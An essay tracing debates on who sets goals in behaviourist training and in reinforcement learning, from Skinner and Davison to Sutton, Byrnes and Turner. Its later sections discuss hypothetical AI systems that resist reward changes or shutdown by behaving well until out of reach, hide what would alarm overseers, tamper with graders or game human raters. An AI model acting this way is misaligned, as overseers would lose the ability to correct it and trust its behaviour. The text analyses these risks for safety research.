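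Kazepides argues that conditioning cannot serve this ideal because it can only teach a pupil *to* do something, such as sit up straight, and not *that* something is so. A parrot that says "2 + 2 = 4" on cue hasn't learned that 2 + 2 = 4, because it doesn't know what the words mean or what would count for or against the claim. Kazepides also separates rewards that are external to an activity, such as money or a smile, from satisfactions internal to it, such as seeing why a proof works. A teacher may start with external rewards in the hope that the pupil will come to care about the internal satisfactions. Skinner uses the word "reinforcer" for both, which hides the change the teacher is trying to bring about.

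Kazepides granted that reinforcement suits the training of habits, which he thought schools were neglecting, and he welcomed Skinner's preference for reward in a society too fond of punishment. But he would ask anyone who treats education purely as a tool, "What is to be your next goal when your present one is achieved?" A planner who answers "survival" has to say what sort of life should survive, and Kazepides thought education exists to address that question.

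The parrot example is a weak objection to Skinner, because a teacher can reward correct answers to problems the pupil has never met, and a parrot would fail those. Rewarding correct final answers made DeepSeek's R1-Zero model good at mathematics, so reinforcement can evidently teach more than a fixed phrase. Kazepides's point still holds in a narrower form. The teacher or answer-checking program needs a standard for which answers are correct before rewarding any of them, and that standard comes from mathematics. If the answer key were wrong, the rewards would strengthen wrong answers just as readily.

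### Who controls the controllers

If ends come from outside the technique, it matters who supplies them. Skinner thought control runs both ways. An experimenter's apparatus controls the pigeon, but the pigeon's behaviour also controls the experimenter, who redesigns the apparatus when the bird does not respond. In society he called this influence countercontrol, meaning anything controlled people do that changes their controllers' behaviour, such as striking against a harsh employer or voting out a government. Skinner did not expect benevolence to protect anybody. He wanted arrangements that expose controllers to the consequences of their control, so he said the designers of a culture should belong to the group they control.

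This practical answer is better than trusting the character of experts, but it has a gap that Skinner himself pointed out. Small children, prisoners, psychiatric patients, frail old people and people with severe intellectual disabilities have little power over their controllers, and he thought this was why they were often mistreated. Meanwhile, psychologists were applying his methods mainly to these groups, because reward programmes work best where staff can watch people all day.

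The psychologist James Holland, who had written a textbook with Skinner, raised a more awkward difficulty. In *Political Implications of Applying Behavioral Psychology*, a paper for a seminar in Mexico City, Holland (1972) accepted that the techniques worked and said that this made them dangerous. At Fort Ord in California, the US Army had put basic training on a token economy, in which people earn points for specified behaviour and exchange them for goods or privileges. Officers and sergeants punched a trainee's card for a good inspection or good shooting, and the trainee could spend the points on a film or a weekend pass. The top third also got a promotion and a pay rise. According to Holland, the two colonels who designed the scheme had learned that punishment provokes countercontrol, and they expected rewards to produce a more effective army.

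The recruits probably preferred the new system. But if rewards provoke less resistance than punishments, a controller who switches to rewards weakens the check that Skinner relied on, whether the objective is good or bad. Skinner saw this danger, and wrote in 1971 that the slavery we should fear is the kind designed so well that nobody revolts. His remedy was to consider the remote consequences for the slaves and for the culture, but someone still has to judge those consequences.

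Holland asked who the client of each programme was. At Fort Ord it was the army, and the soldier only received the treatment. He suspected that the staff were the clients on many hospital wards, since patients earned tokens for making beds and sweeping floors. His ugliest example is a 1967 research proposal on counterinsurgency in Thailand, for which the American Institutes for Research obtained more than a million dollars. The proposal said that food offered in exchange for services is sometimes a weak incentive, and that burning the crops could strengthen it. The suggestion is sound behavioural science, because hunger does make food more reinforcing.

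He also found a few programmes in which the people affected set the terms. Organisers of a welfare rights group first paid members "freedom money" for coming to meetings, and the members later decided what earned it. At Mendocino State Hospital in California, alcoholic patients studied behavioural psychology, identified the situations that made them anxious and ran the treatment on one another. Holland called such cases possible but rare. They used the same principles as the army's scheme but differed in who chose the target.

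### Quiet classrooms

Practitioners themselves soon disagreed about which behaviours to target. Richard Winett and Robin Winkler published the best-known complaint in 1972, in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, the main outlet for Skinner's followers who worked on practical problems. They reviewed fourteen of the journal's articles on classroom programmes and listed the behaviours each one encouraged or discouraged. Pupils earned rewards for staying in their seats and looking at the teacher or the book. The programmes tried to reduce behaviours such as walking about, talking to other children, and even laughing and singing. Winett and Winkler summed up the ideal pupil in their subtitle as still, quiet and docile.

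Holland had noticed the same thing in a kindergarten, where the psychologist Todd Risley offered "survival training" to children about to enter ordinary schools. They learned to line up, sit quietly and avoid talk that a teacher might find disruptive. Holland thought this looked more like capitulation than survival.

The children did become quieter, and nobody in this argument said that the programmes had failed. Daniel O'Leary, a psychologist who had run such programmes, replied that Winett and Winkler had left out studies that rewarded academic work or encouraged children to talk, but he agreed that the choice of target behaviour deserved scrutiny.

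Part of the dispute could be tested by experiment. Teachers wanted quiet largely because they assumed that quiet children learn more. In 1974 Teodoro Ayllon and Michael Roberts rewarded five disruptive boys only for their reading performance, and the boys became less disruptive as their reading improved. A result like that can give a teacher who wanted silence for the sake of learning a reason to drop it as a target, but it doesn't give one to a teacher who wants obedient children or change the mind of a parent who thinks that a seven-year-old should be free to sing.

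### Requests to change sexual orientation

Gerald Davison challenged the argument that behaviour therapists' adult clients, unlike schoolchildren, choose their own goals. He did so in 1974 as president of the Association for Advancement of Behavior Therapy, and published his case in 1976. At the time, many therapists offered treatment to make homosexual clients heterosexual, and Davison himself had worked on methods for redirecting sexual desire. He proposed that therapists stop offering such treatment, even to clients who asked for it.

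Davison's first reason was his doubt that clients' requests for treatment were voluntary in any sense that settled whether therapists should grant them, since a man who has spent his life among people who despise homosexuality may well ask to be cured of it. His second was that therapists who offer a treatment imply that there is something to treat, and so support the prejudice that sends clients to them, whether or not the treatment works. He recommended that therapists help homosexual clients with problems anyone might have, such as anxiety or an unhappy relationship.

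Critics replied in 1978 that Davison's position denied clients a right to the treatment they wanted. They had a point, since a therapist who overrules a client's stated goal is also imposing one. Davison's answer, *Not Can But Ought*, treated the question as one of ethics rather than effectiveness. A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that efforts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm. That is another reason to stop such efforts, but Davison's argument did not depend on it.

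Davison's argument uses Skinner's reply to Rogers against Skinner. Skinner had said that a person's history produces their choices. Davison agreed, but saw in the client's history a reason to distrust the client's choice. This required him to judge that prejudice was a bad influence, and a list of the reinforcers in the client's past would not have included that judgment.

The question was starker for therapists who worked with children, because the parents made the request. In 1974 George Rekers and Ivar Lovaas described training a boy of nearly five to play in ways they considered masculine. The *Library of the History of Autism Research, Behaviorism & Psychiatry*, an online archive, lists the dispute that followed in 1977, including Winkler's paper *What Type of Sex-Role Behavior Should Behavior Modifiers Promote?* Few people would ask that about treating a spider phobia, because the therapist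 and patient agree on what counts as better.

### Asking the people affected

Montrose Wolf, the first editor of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, proposed a general remedy in 1978, which he called social validity. He argued that practitioners should ask the people affected by a programme whether they want its goals, find its procedures acceptable, and are satisfied with its results, including the unexpected ones. This was a considerable concession for a behaviourist, because Skinner's followers had learned to distrust such opinions. Wolf thought they had no choice, because the journal was meant to deal with problems of social importance and he could see no way to measure importance except by asking people.

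Asking the people in a programme what they prefer can change how it is run. Researchers at Achievement Place, a group home in Kansas for young people in trouble with the law, asked the residents how they liked staff to treat them and then trained staff to behave that way. In doing so, the researchers gave the residents a form of countercontrol that did not require them to revolt.

Wolf's questionnaire brings in ends from outside the training, as Rogers said someone must, but it does not settle who should be asked. Teachers would have approved the goals of many of the classrooms that Winett and Winkler criticised. The parents of the boy in the Rekers and Lovaas study wanted the treatment. As with Skinner's planned community, participants may approve of a programme only because it has changed what they want.

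### Goals in autism therapy

The longest-running dispute concerns applied behaviour analysis for autistic children, which uses reinforcement to teach skills and reduce unwanted behaviour, often for many hours a week. In 1987 Lovaas reported that nine of nineteen young children who received his intensive programme had reached normal intellectual and educational functioning. Psychologists have disputed the strength of that evidence ever since. Autistic adults have raised a different objection, that looking normal was the wrong goal.

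For example, in 1977 the psychologist Richard Foxx published a procedure for increasing eye contact in autistic children, and many later programmes made it an early target. Many autistic people say that eye contact is distressing and that they listen better without it. Therapists also often tried to suppress hand-flapping and rocking. In a study published in 2019, Steven Kapp and colleagues interviewed thirty-two autistic adults and found that many used such movements to calm themselves or to cope with overwhelming surroundings, and objected to treatment aimed at eliminating them. A therapist who counted the movements would have recorded a decrease as progress, even if the child had lost a way of coping.

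Some critics reject the procedures as well, including programmes that made food depend on compliance. Defenders answer that practice has changed a great deal since the 1960s, and that many children have gained speech, safety and independence which they and their families value. In 2022 Justin Leaf and colleagues, who included behaviour analysts, parents and autistic people, addressed the complaints, discussing both the evidence that the methods work and, as a separate question, the choice of goals. The two sides disagree most about children who cannot speak for themselves. Autistic adults who can speak may be better able than a parent to judge a childhood like their own, but their needs may differ from those of a child who injures himself or runs into traffic.

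### What Skinner's defenders can still say

A follower of Skinner could explain this whole history as countercontrol. Critics published, former clients protested, practitioners found some of their old targets less rewarding to pursue, and the targets changed, all without anyone stepping outside the causal order. This explanation may well be correct. But the same kind of explanation would apply equally well if the protests had failed and therapists had gone on training boys to play with toys considered appropriate for boys, so it gives no reason to call the change an improvement.

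A better defence is that most of the bad targets were poor means to further ends. Silence did little for learning, and suppressing a child's rocking removed something that helped him cope. Critics of these programmes often relied on facts about consequences that the original trainers had missed, and Skinner had always urged people to look at consequences, especially remote ones. This defence explains much of what went wrong, but it works best where the parties already share a further aim, such as the child's learning or comfort. Davison's critics and the parents of the boy in the 1974 study did not obviously share such an aim with their opponents, and more data on the effects of treatment would not have fully resolved their disagreements.

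Skinner's defenders can also repeat his 1962 challenge and ask what other source of knowledge the critics have. Winett, Winkler, Davison and Wolf mostly drew on ordinary moral opinion: children should be able to laugh, prejudice is a poor reason for treatment, and people should have a say in what others do to them. Behaviourists can fairly ask what gives these opinions authority, but they must rely on some of them whenever they choose a target behaviour.

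## The view in reinforcement learning that reward defines the goal

Rogers and Skinner were arguing about people, who want things before anyone trains them. A program has no preferences until someone gives it a standard of success, so many reinforcement learning researchers conclude that its goal comes from the reward function.

### Two hypotheses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who invented several of the field's main techniques, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

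If the goal is to reach the station quickly, the designer can set a reward of −1 for every minute before arrival. Walking takes 12 minutes, for a total of −12. A bus takes 8 minutes half the time and 20 minutes the other half, for an expected total of −14, so walking has the higher expected reward. But a traveller whose train leaves in ten minutes should take the bus, because walking would always miss the train. The designer would have to express that goal with a different reward, such as 1 for catching the train and 0 for missing it.

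*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

Sutton and three co-authors make a different claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They suggest that the abilities people associate with intelligence arise because they help to maximise reward in a complicated world. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about them. Their main machine example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step. Earlier researchers had tried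 to build separate skills for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero developed all of these while learning to win, and found openings new to human players.

Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their hypothesis with the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, while theirs is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one of those goals. Either could be true without the other. A machine might become intelligent by maximising a number even if some human purposes cannot be represented by a single number. Or perhaps a number can represent every purpose, but no algorithm will ever learn language from a simple reward.

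The hypothesis in "Reward is enough" (2021) gives a designer little help in choosing a goal. The paper describes a machine that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, the machine might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a corporation. The paper concludes that intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. If this is right, a machine's intelligence is no evidence that its goal is sensible, since collecting pebbles would have produced much the same abilities as curing diseases.

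### Sutton's argument that right action needs reward

Sutton made a stronger claim for reward in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was arguing that large language models are not a good basis for further progress. He said that a model that has learned only to continue human text can't find out during ordinary use whether it said the right thing, because nothing defines the right thing to say: "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse." In reinforcement learning, he said, the right thing to do is whatever gets reward.

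Patel suggested that such a model does have the goal of predicting the next word. Sutton replied that this is not a goal about the world, since predicting the words doesn't change which words come. He accepted that predictions have their own ground truth, because one can wait and see what happens. But a perfect forecast of rain doesn't settle whether to go out. Silver and colleagues had made the same point in 2021, writing that prediction supplies no principle for choosing actions.

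A reward can guide actions even if it arrives years later. Patel raised the case of a founder who works on a company for ten years before selling it. Reinforcement learning programs deal with such delays by learning a value function, an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s. After each move from a state s to a new state s′, a method called temporal difference learning calculates

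δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and γ the discount factor. Suppose a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. It rates an even position at 0, captures a piece and rates the new position at 0.4. No reward has arrived, but δ is 0.4, and this rise strengthens the move that led to the capture. The program can therefore learn to value captures although its designer rewarded only wins, and it can learn to give up a piece when that improves its chances.

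This explains well how one distant result can organise many smaller steps. As a criticism of language models, it applies mainly to the first stage of their training. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton accepted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. By Sutton's definition, any model trained with a reward model or an answer-checking program also has a right thing to say during that training, which is whatever the grader scores highest.

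The argument doesn't show that standards of better and worse have to start as rewards. A route-finding program can search a map for the shortest path without receiving any reward. Sutton could restate its standard as a reward of −1 per kilometre, and if the reward hypothesis is right, such a restatement is always possible. But that reward would express a preference for short routes that somebody already had.

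"Right" also has a narrow meaning here. If a company trains a debt-collection program by rewarding it for the money it recovers, and threats recover the most money, then threatening people is right in Sutton's sense. An engineer can use that sense to judge whether the program is improving, but not whether the company should collect debts that way.

Patel then asked what the reward function of a general, human-level learning machine would be. Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He said it is winning for a chess player, perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel, and avoiding pain and gaining pleasure for animals in general. He thought there should also be a component for coming to understand one's surroundings better.

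He presumably meant that the theory works with any reward function, which is correct and a large part of its appeal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe the theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards," which they regard as both a strength and a weakness. Sutton's account of right action therefore depends on a choice of reward function that it doesn't help anyone make.

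### Who chose the numbers

In *The Reward Problem*, the AI researcher Kory Mathewson (2024) examined where the rewards in well-known reinforcement learning successes came from. One example is Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The program earns more reward the longer the pole stays up, because the people who wrote the exercise decided that an upright pole was good and coded the reward accordingly.

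Even though Go already has winners and losers, the developers of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had to make a small decision about how to define its reward. Human players usually stop when both agree that the game is over, and rule sets differ in rare cases about the score. A program needs a result for every possible final position, so the developers adopted the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give any position a definite score.

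OpenAI's engineers made many more decisions for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight each other. They rewarded the program with a weighted sum of several signals from the game. People who knew the game well chose the signals and weights at the start, based on what they thought mattered, and the team changed them a handful of times in light of results. When the engineers tried rewarding only wins and losses, the program learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle of training. The hand-set weights thus served a goal the engineers already had, which was winning, and the engineers could tell whether a weight was helping by checking whether the program won more.

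Sony's engineers also revised their reward when training a program to play the racing game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress around the track. When the opponent was fast, the program learned to follow it and collect the reward for progress without risking a collision, so the engineers added a reward for overtaking. They saw the need for this by watching the car, which wasn't racing the way they had in mind, and not from anything in the original reward.

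Mathewson concludes that rewards come from humans, and sees some irony in this. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* had argued that AI methods that learn for themselves eventually outperform those that build in human knowledge. Yet researchers automated the search for good moves while still writing the rewards by hand. Mathewson would like to automate more of the reward writing too, though he expects people to keep judging whether the resulting behaviour is good.

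### Letting evolution choose

Squirrels are an obvious counterexample, since nobody programmed them to dislike hunger. Singh and colleagues turned the evolutionary explanation into a method for finding reward functions. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a program lives out a lifetime in some environment and learns to maximise its reward. In the outer loop, a search tries many reward functions and keeps the one whose learners do best by a separate measure called fitness. In symbols, the best reward function is

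r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments that the learner might meet. The learner itself never maximises F.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested whether the best reward is fitness itself. They used a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

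The researchers compared three birds, averaging each over 200 sampled environments. One got a reward only for eating, and ate about 1.1 worms in its whole life. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 60.5. The bird with the best reward function that the search found ate about 408.7. Its reward was

0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

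where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Something it did two steps ago earns half of the second term, and something it did a hundred steps ago earns nearly all of it. This bird therefore kept visiting corridors it had not tried recently, which is where the worms were.

The best reward function gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, although the experimenters counted only the number of worms eaten. Someone who read the function without knowing about the search might think the experimenters wanted an agent that explores. In the 2009 paper's own experiment, fitness was the number of time steps when a creature was not hungry, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst as well as hunger. Some of the others rewarded relief from thirst so much that the creature drank at the expense of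 eating.

These results explain how an animal could come to care about play or exploration for their own sake, and help explain why animals don't pursue reproduction as such. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the 2021 hypothesis, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress that evolution selects for reproductive success, while animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the desire for company.

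The search found a reward that was good only relative to a fitness function, which Singh and colleagues write that they "directly specify." They remark that they could just as well have counted offspring instead of meals. If they had counted the hours the bird spent in the top corridor, the same search would have found a reward suited to a bird that stays there. The outer loop solves the hard problem of finding a reward that a limited learner can use well, but it begins after someone has decided what the learner is for.

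In nature, nobody chooses the fitness function. Some animals leave more descendants than others, and their drives spread. An engineer could imitate this by releasing programs to compete for computing time and letting the successful ones copy themselves. Nobody would have chosen the fitness function there either, but the programs would end up with whatever drives helped them spread, and the engineer would have no reason to expect those drives to suit people. Skinner's defence of cultural survival had the same problem, because explaining a standard does not give anyone a reason to adopt it.

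### Rewards taken from the world

David Silver and Sutton proposed another source of rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. In RLHF, for example, an annotator might pick the better-looking of two cake recipes. A system trained on such ratings can't learn that an odd-looking recipe makes a delicious cake if the annotators always reject it. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call this kind of reward grounded, because it measures a consequence of the action. Other grounded signals include exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels, profit and the strength of a material.

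No single signal would be enough to train a generally useful assistant, so the authors suggest using a neural network as the reward function. The network takes the system's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam marks. Developers adjust the network using the user's occasional reports of how satisfied they are. The lower level of training maximises the grounded signals, while the upper level chooses among those signals to make the user's feedback as favourable as possible.

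The design has the same two loops as the bird experiment, with the user's satisfaction in place of worms eaten. Its advantage over ordinary RLHF is that a few reports from the user can direct a great deal of learning from measurements, and the user judges results that have actually happened. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that one may regard the human feedback as the system's overall objective and the measurements as means to it. So although the measurements come from the world, the user still determines which of them count.

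### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning systems safe motives, objected in 2025 that the plan would produce dangerous machines. He first argues that a sufficiently capable system that maximised a user's fitness readings would have reason to force the user to exercise. He thinks that maximising any of the available signals would lead to some outcome of this kind, and that combining them doesn't remove the problem. Even with a hundred signals, if every mixture is dangerous when a powerful system maximises it, an upper level that selects a mixture can only select a dangerous one.

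Engineers already find and fix faults in rewards by running a system, watching it and changing the reward when it misbehaves, as Sony's engineers did. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but he also argues that it would fail once a system could foresee that its programmers might change its reward or switch it off. A system that wanted something its programmers didn't want would then treat their intervention as an obstacle to plan around, perhaps by behaving well until it was out of their reach.

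Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of this. They argue that developers can often correct a bad reward function step by step. If a system is making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People similarly set targets for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They also note that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow a system's progress and give people longer to notice mistakes. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment," and that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act alone for long periods.

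This is a good reply for mistakes that people can see and undo. A fitness assistant that nags its user will get poor feedback, and the next version of its reward can put less weight on steps taken. The reply also weakens Byrnes's first point, because a reward need not be safe at its extreme if someone revises it well before then. But whether anyone can revise it depends on his second point, and there the reply relies on an assumption he disputes. Signs of human concern can correct the reward only if the system lets people see accurately what it is doing and act on what they see. Making concern part of the reward would not be enough, since a system can reduce signs of concern by hiding whatever would cause it.

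Byrnes believes that a safe reward function probably exists, though he knows of none, and he has not shown that every possible mixture of signals is dangerous. His argument is about future systems that learn nearly everything from reinforcement, rather than language models that begin by imitating people. He assumes that such systems will pursue something close to what their rewards measure. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes this, arguing that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal.

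### What the designer still has to decide

Once a designer has fixed a reward function, a discount factor and an environment, every policy has an expected return, and a policy with a higher return is better by that standard. The designer needn't know how to achieve the goal or have any examples of people achieving it. AlphaZero's developers could not have described the openings it discovered, but those openings earned reward because they led to wins. To this extent the view is right, since reward can define a goal exactly enough for an algorithm to work towards it, and can lead to solutions that no human would have approved in advance.

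The reward is a way of writing down an objective that someone has already specified. Better algorithms don't reduce the designer's part in specifying it. An improved learner would be better at whatever the reward counted, whether that was pebbles collected or money recovered from debtors.

The choice of reward matters in Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot whose only goal is to maximise cleanliness. They mention in a footnote that a person might judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection. The robot would need to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things go, and have enough social intelligence "to encourage young children to make less mess." They say this ability would emerge from a simple reward, and it probably would. But the parents may prefer children who bake and spill flour, much as Winett and Winkler preferred classrooms where children could laugh. A reward for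 cleanliness gives that preference no weight. The designer would have to think of it, decide how much mess to accept for the children's enjoyment, and decide whether to ask the parents or the children.

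## The view that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the goal

Byrnes assumes that a trained system will pursue something close to what its rewards measure, and engineers often talk as if this were obvious. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that earns points for correct answers and for putting its answer in a box. Because the problems are too hard for it, its accuracy stays near zero while its formatting score climbs to the maximum. The guide says the model will "chase" whichever reward it can reach.

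Those scores are also consistent with a model that was not pursuing reward. Boxed answers earned points, so training made them more frequent. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward works this way in general. It changes a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does, and the resulting policy need not represent the reward or have it as a goal.

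### What one reward does to a policy

The simplest illustration is REINFORCE, an algorithm that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each action it applies this update:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, R for the reward, and α for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a it took in state s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that when rewards arrive over many steps, R is the return from that action onwards.

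Suppose a policy has only two actions, A and B, and consists of one number for each, called a preference. If x is the preference for A and y the preference for B, the softmax function turns them into a probability:

P(A) = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

The preferences x and y both start at zero, so P(A) is 0.50. The policy samples A and receives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient of log P(A) is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 with respect to x and −P(B) = −0.5 with respect to y. The update therefore adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 to x and subtracts 0.25 from y, which raises P(A) to about 0.62. Sampling and rewarding A again would raise it to about 0.71.

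The policy consists only of the two preferences, and neither is a record of the reward. A penalty of 1 for choosing B at the start would have produced the same two numbers, as would a reward of 2 for choosing A with half the learning rate. Someone who examined only the finished policy could not tell which had happened.

Suppose that the reward for A falls to zero after the first update. The next update is 0.5 × 0 × the gradient, which is zero, so the policy keeps choosing A 62% of the time, however often A goes unrewarded. Practical versions of the algorithm usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of recent rewards, so that a reward below the baseline makes the action less likely. With a baseline of 1, one unrewarded choice of A would lower its probability to about 53%. The habit would then die out, much as pecking does in a pigeon that no longer gets food, but only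 if training continues for further trials.

An agent that plans responds differently. Suppose it has learned that action A produces food and action B produces water, and it values food at 1 and water at 0.2. It compares the two outcomes and chooses A. If it then eats its fill and values food at 0, it chooses B the next time, without first having to try A again and find the food unrewarding. Psychologists use this difference to test whether a trained animal is acting for an outcome or out of habit.

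### Why Turner expects other goals

Thorndike thought that a cat in a puzzle box expects nothing. Turner accepts that a trained system may come to have goals, and argues only that reward is unlikely to be the main one. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, which is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish and none about the button. If the robot has come to care about getting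 rubbish into bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead.

Someone might object that the robot could have learned from the start to put rubbish away for the sake of the reward. Turner answers that it could equally have learned to do so for the sake of the room's blue walls, and that nobody worries about that. The comparison is imperfect because the reward, unlike the colour of the walls, depends on what the robot does. A robot that understood the reward could therefore use it to choose between actions.

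Turner also responds to mathematical proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually reach the policy with the highest return. If those proofs applied to people, he says, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict. A very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would raise the estimated value of every step toward it, until the learner set off to get it. But the proofs require the learner to explore thoroughly, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real system can therefore finish training without ever trying the actions that would have made it care about reward.

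The REINFORCE formula strongly supports the modest part of this argument, that an update can strengthen a behaviour without putting any representation of reward into the policy. Turner's prediction about which goals a large network will acquire is less well supported, because it depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. He admits that he is speculating about this in English without knowing how well English concepts describe the changes inside a network.

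He also corrected his account of the mechanism. In the original essay, he held that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he wrote that this isn't true in general, and that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This matters for the robot because the gradient points to whatever changes would make the rewarded action more probable, which may include changes to parts of the network that had little to do with the original choice.

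### Whether a reward function expresses a goal at all

Turner also prefers to read a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, to be judged by the behaviour it produces. Many researchers instead read it as a ranking of outcomes, which might give a tidy room a higher value than an untidy one. On Turner's reading, designers can stop searching for a reward function that would be safe for a powerful system to maximise, because they will not get a system that maximises it.

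Bonuses like the one for touching a football fit his reading, since a designer adds them only to help the program learn. But the designer also needs a way to judge whether the program has improved, and the reward for winning provides one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had drawn a related distinction in 2019 between the objective used in training and the objective a trained system pursues. He answered Turner that people do often write reward functions as objectives. The two readings are compatible, because a reward of 1 for winning can specify exactly what the designer wants without making winning the program's goal.

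One commenter on the essay suggested distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target. REINFORCE adjusts parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, so reward is the algorithm's target in a mathematical sense. In the two-action example, the policy is two numbers and has no target, even though the algorithm targets reward throughout.

### Planners

Some systems choose their actions by predicting reward. To pick a move, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and estimated how likely each was to lead to a win, partly by playing simulated games to the end and scoring them +1 or −1. On any ordinary reading, it was optimising reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, maximises reward by definition, but he doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the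 essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the consequences of actions. They include REINFORCE and PPO, an algorithm that developers have often used for RLHF.

The restriction was necessary, though a system can plan for reward without having the reward signal as its goal. AlphaGo's search covered only moves on the board, so it could never include a plan to tamper with the scoring. A planner whose model of the world included its own grader could evaluate such a plan, and Byrnes worries about this kind of system. In the comments on Turner's essay, he offered a friendly amendment, the softer claim that an agent "won't necessarily try to maximize reward."

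Other critics think even the restricted claim is too strong, because an algorithm that does no planning can train a network that plans. Suppose only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input and no memory learns from REINFORCE to choose the left lever. If the experimenter stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing the left.

The experimenter can instead use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and feed it the history of its rewards. The algorithm is still REINFORCE, but the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training. The experimenter then freezes the parameters and switches the rewarded lever again. The network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one without any update to its parameters. It has learned a procedure for finding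 the rewarded lever and choosing it.

This is a good counterexample to any claim that model-free training produces only fixed habits. Whether a network learns more than habits can also depend on its memory, its inputs and the variety of its training, not just on the type of algorithm. It is harder to tell whether the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. His definition compares the reward with the task, and here the task is to get the reward, so the lever experiment cannot distinguish the two.

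### What training selects for

Training tends to replace policies that get less reward with ones that get more, whatever their goals. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued from this in his reply to Turner. He said that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first approach.

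Turner had anticipated an argument from selection, and replied that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success itself. He added that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a program gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

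That answer works when the reward always matches the task, which is rare. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that a model trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the human will rate highest. If annotators overrate confident answers, for example, a model that predicts their ratings will outscore one that tries to be accurate. Byrnes replied that other features of the training algorithm can still favour the policy that scores slightly lower.

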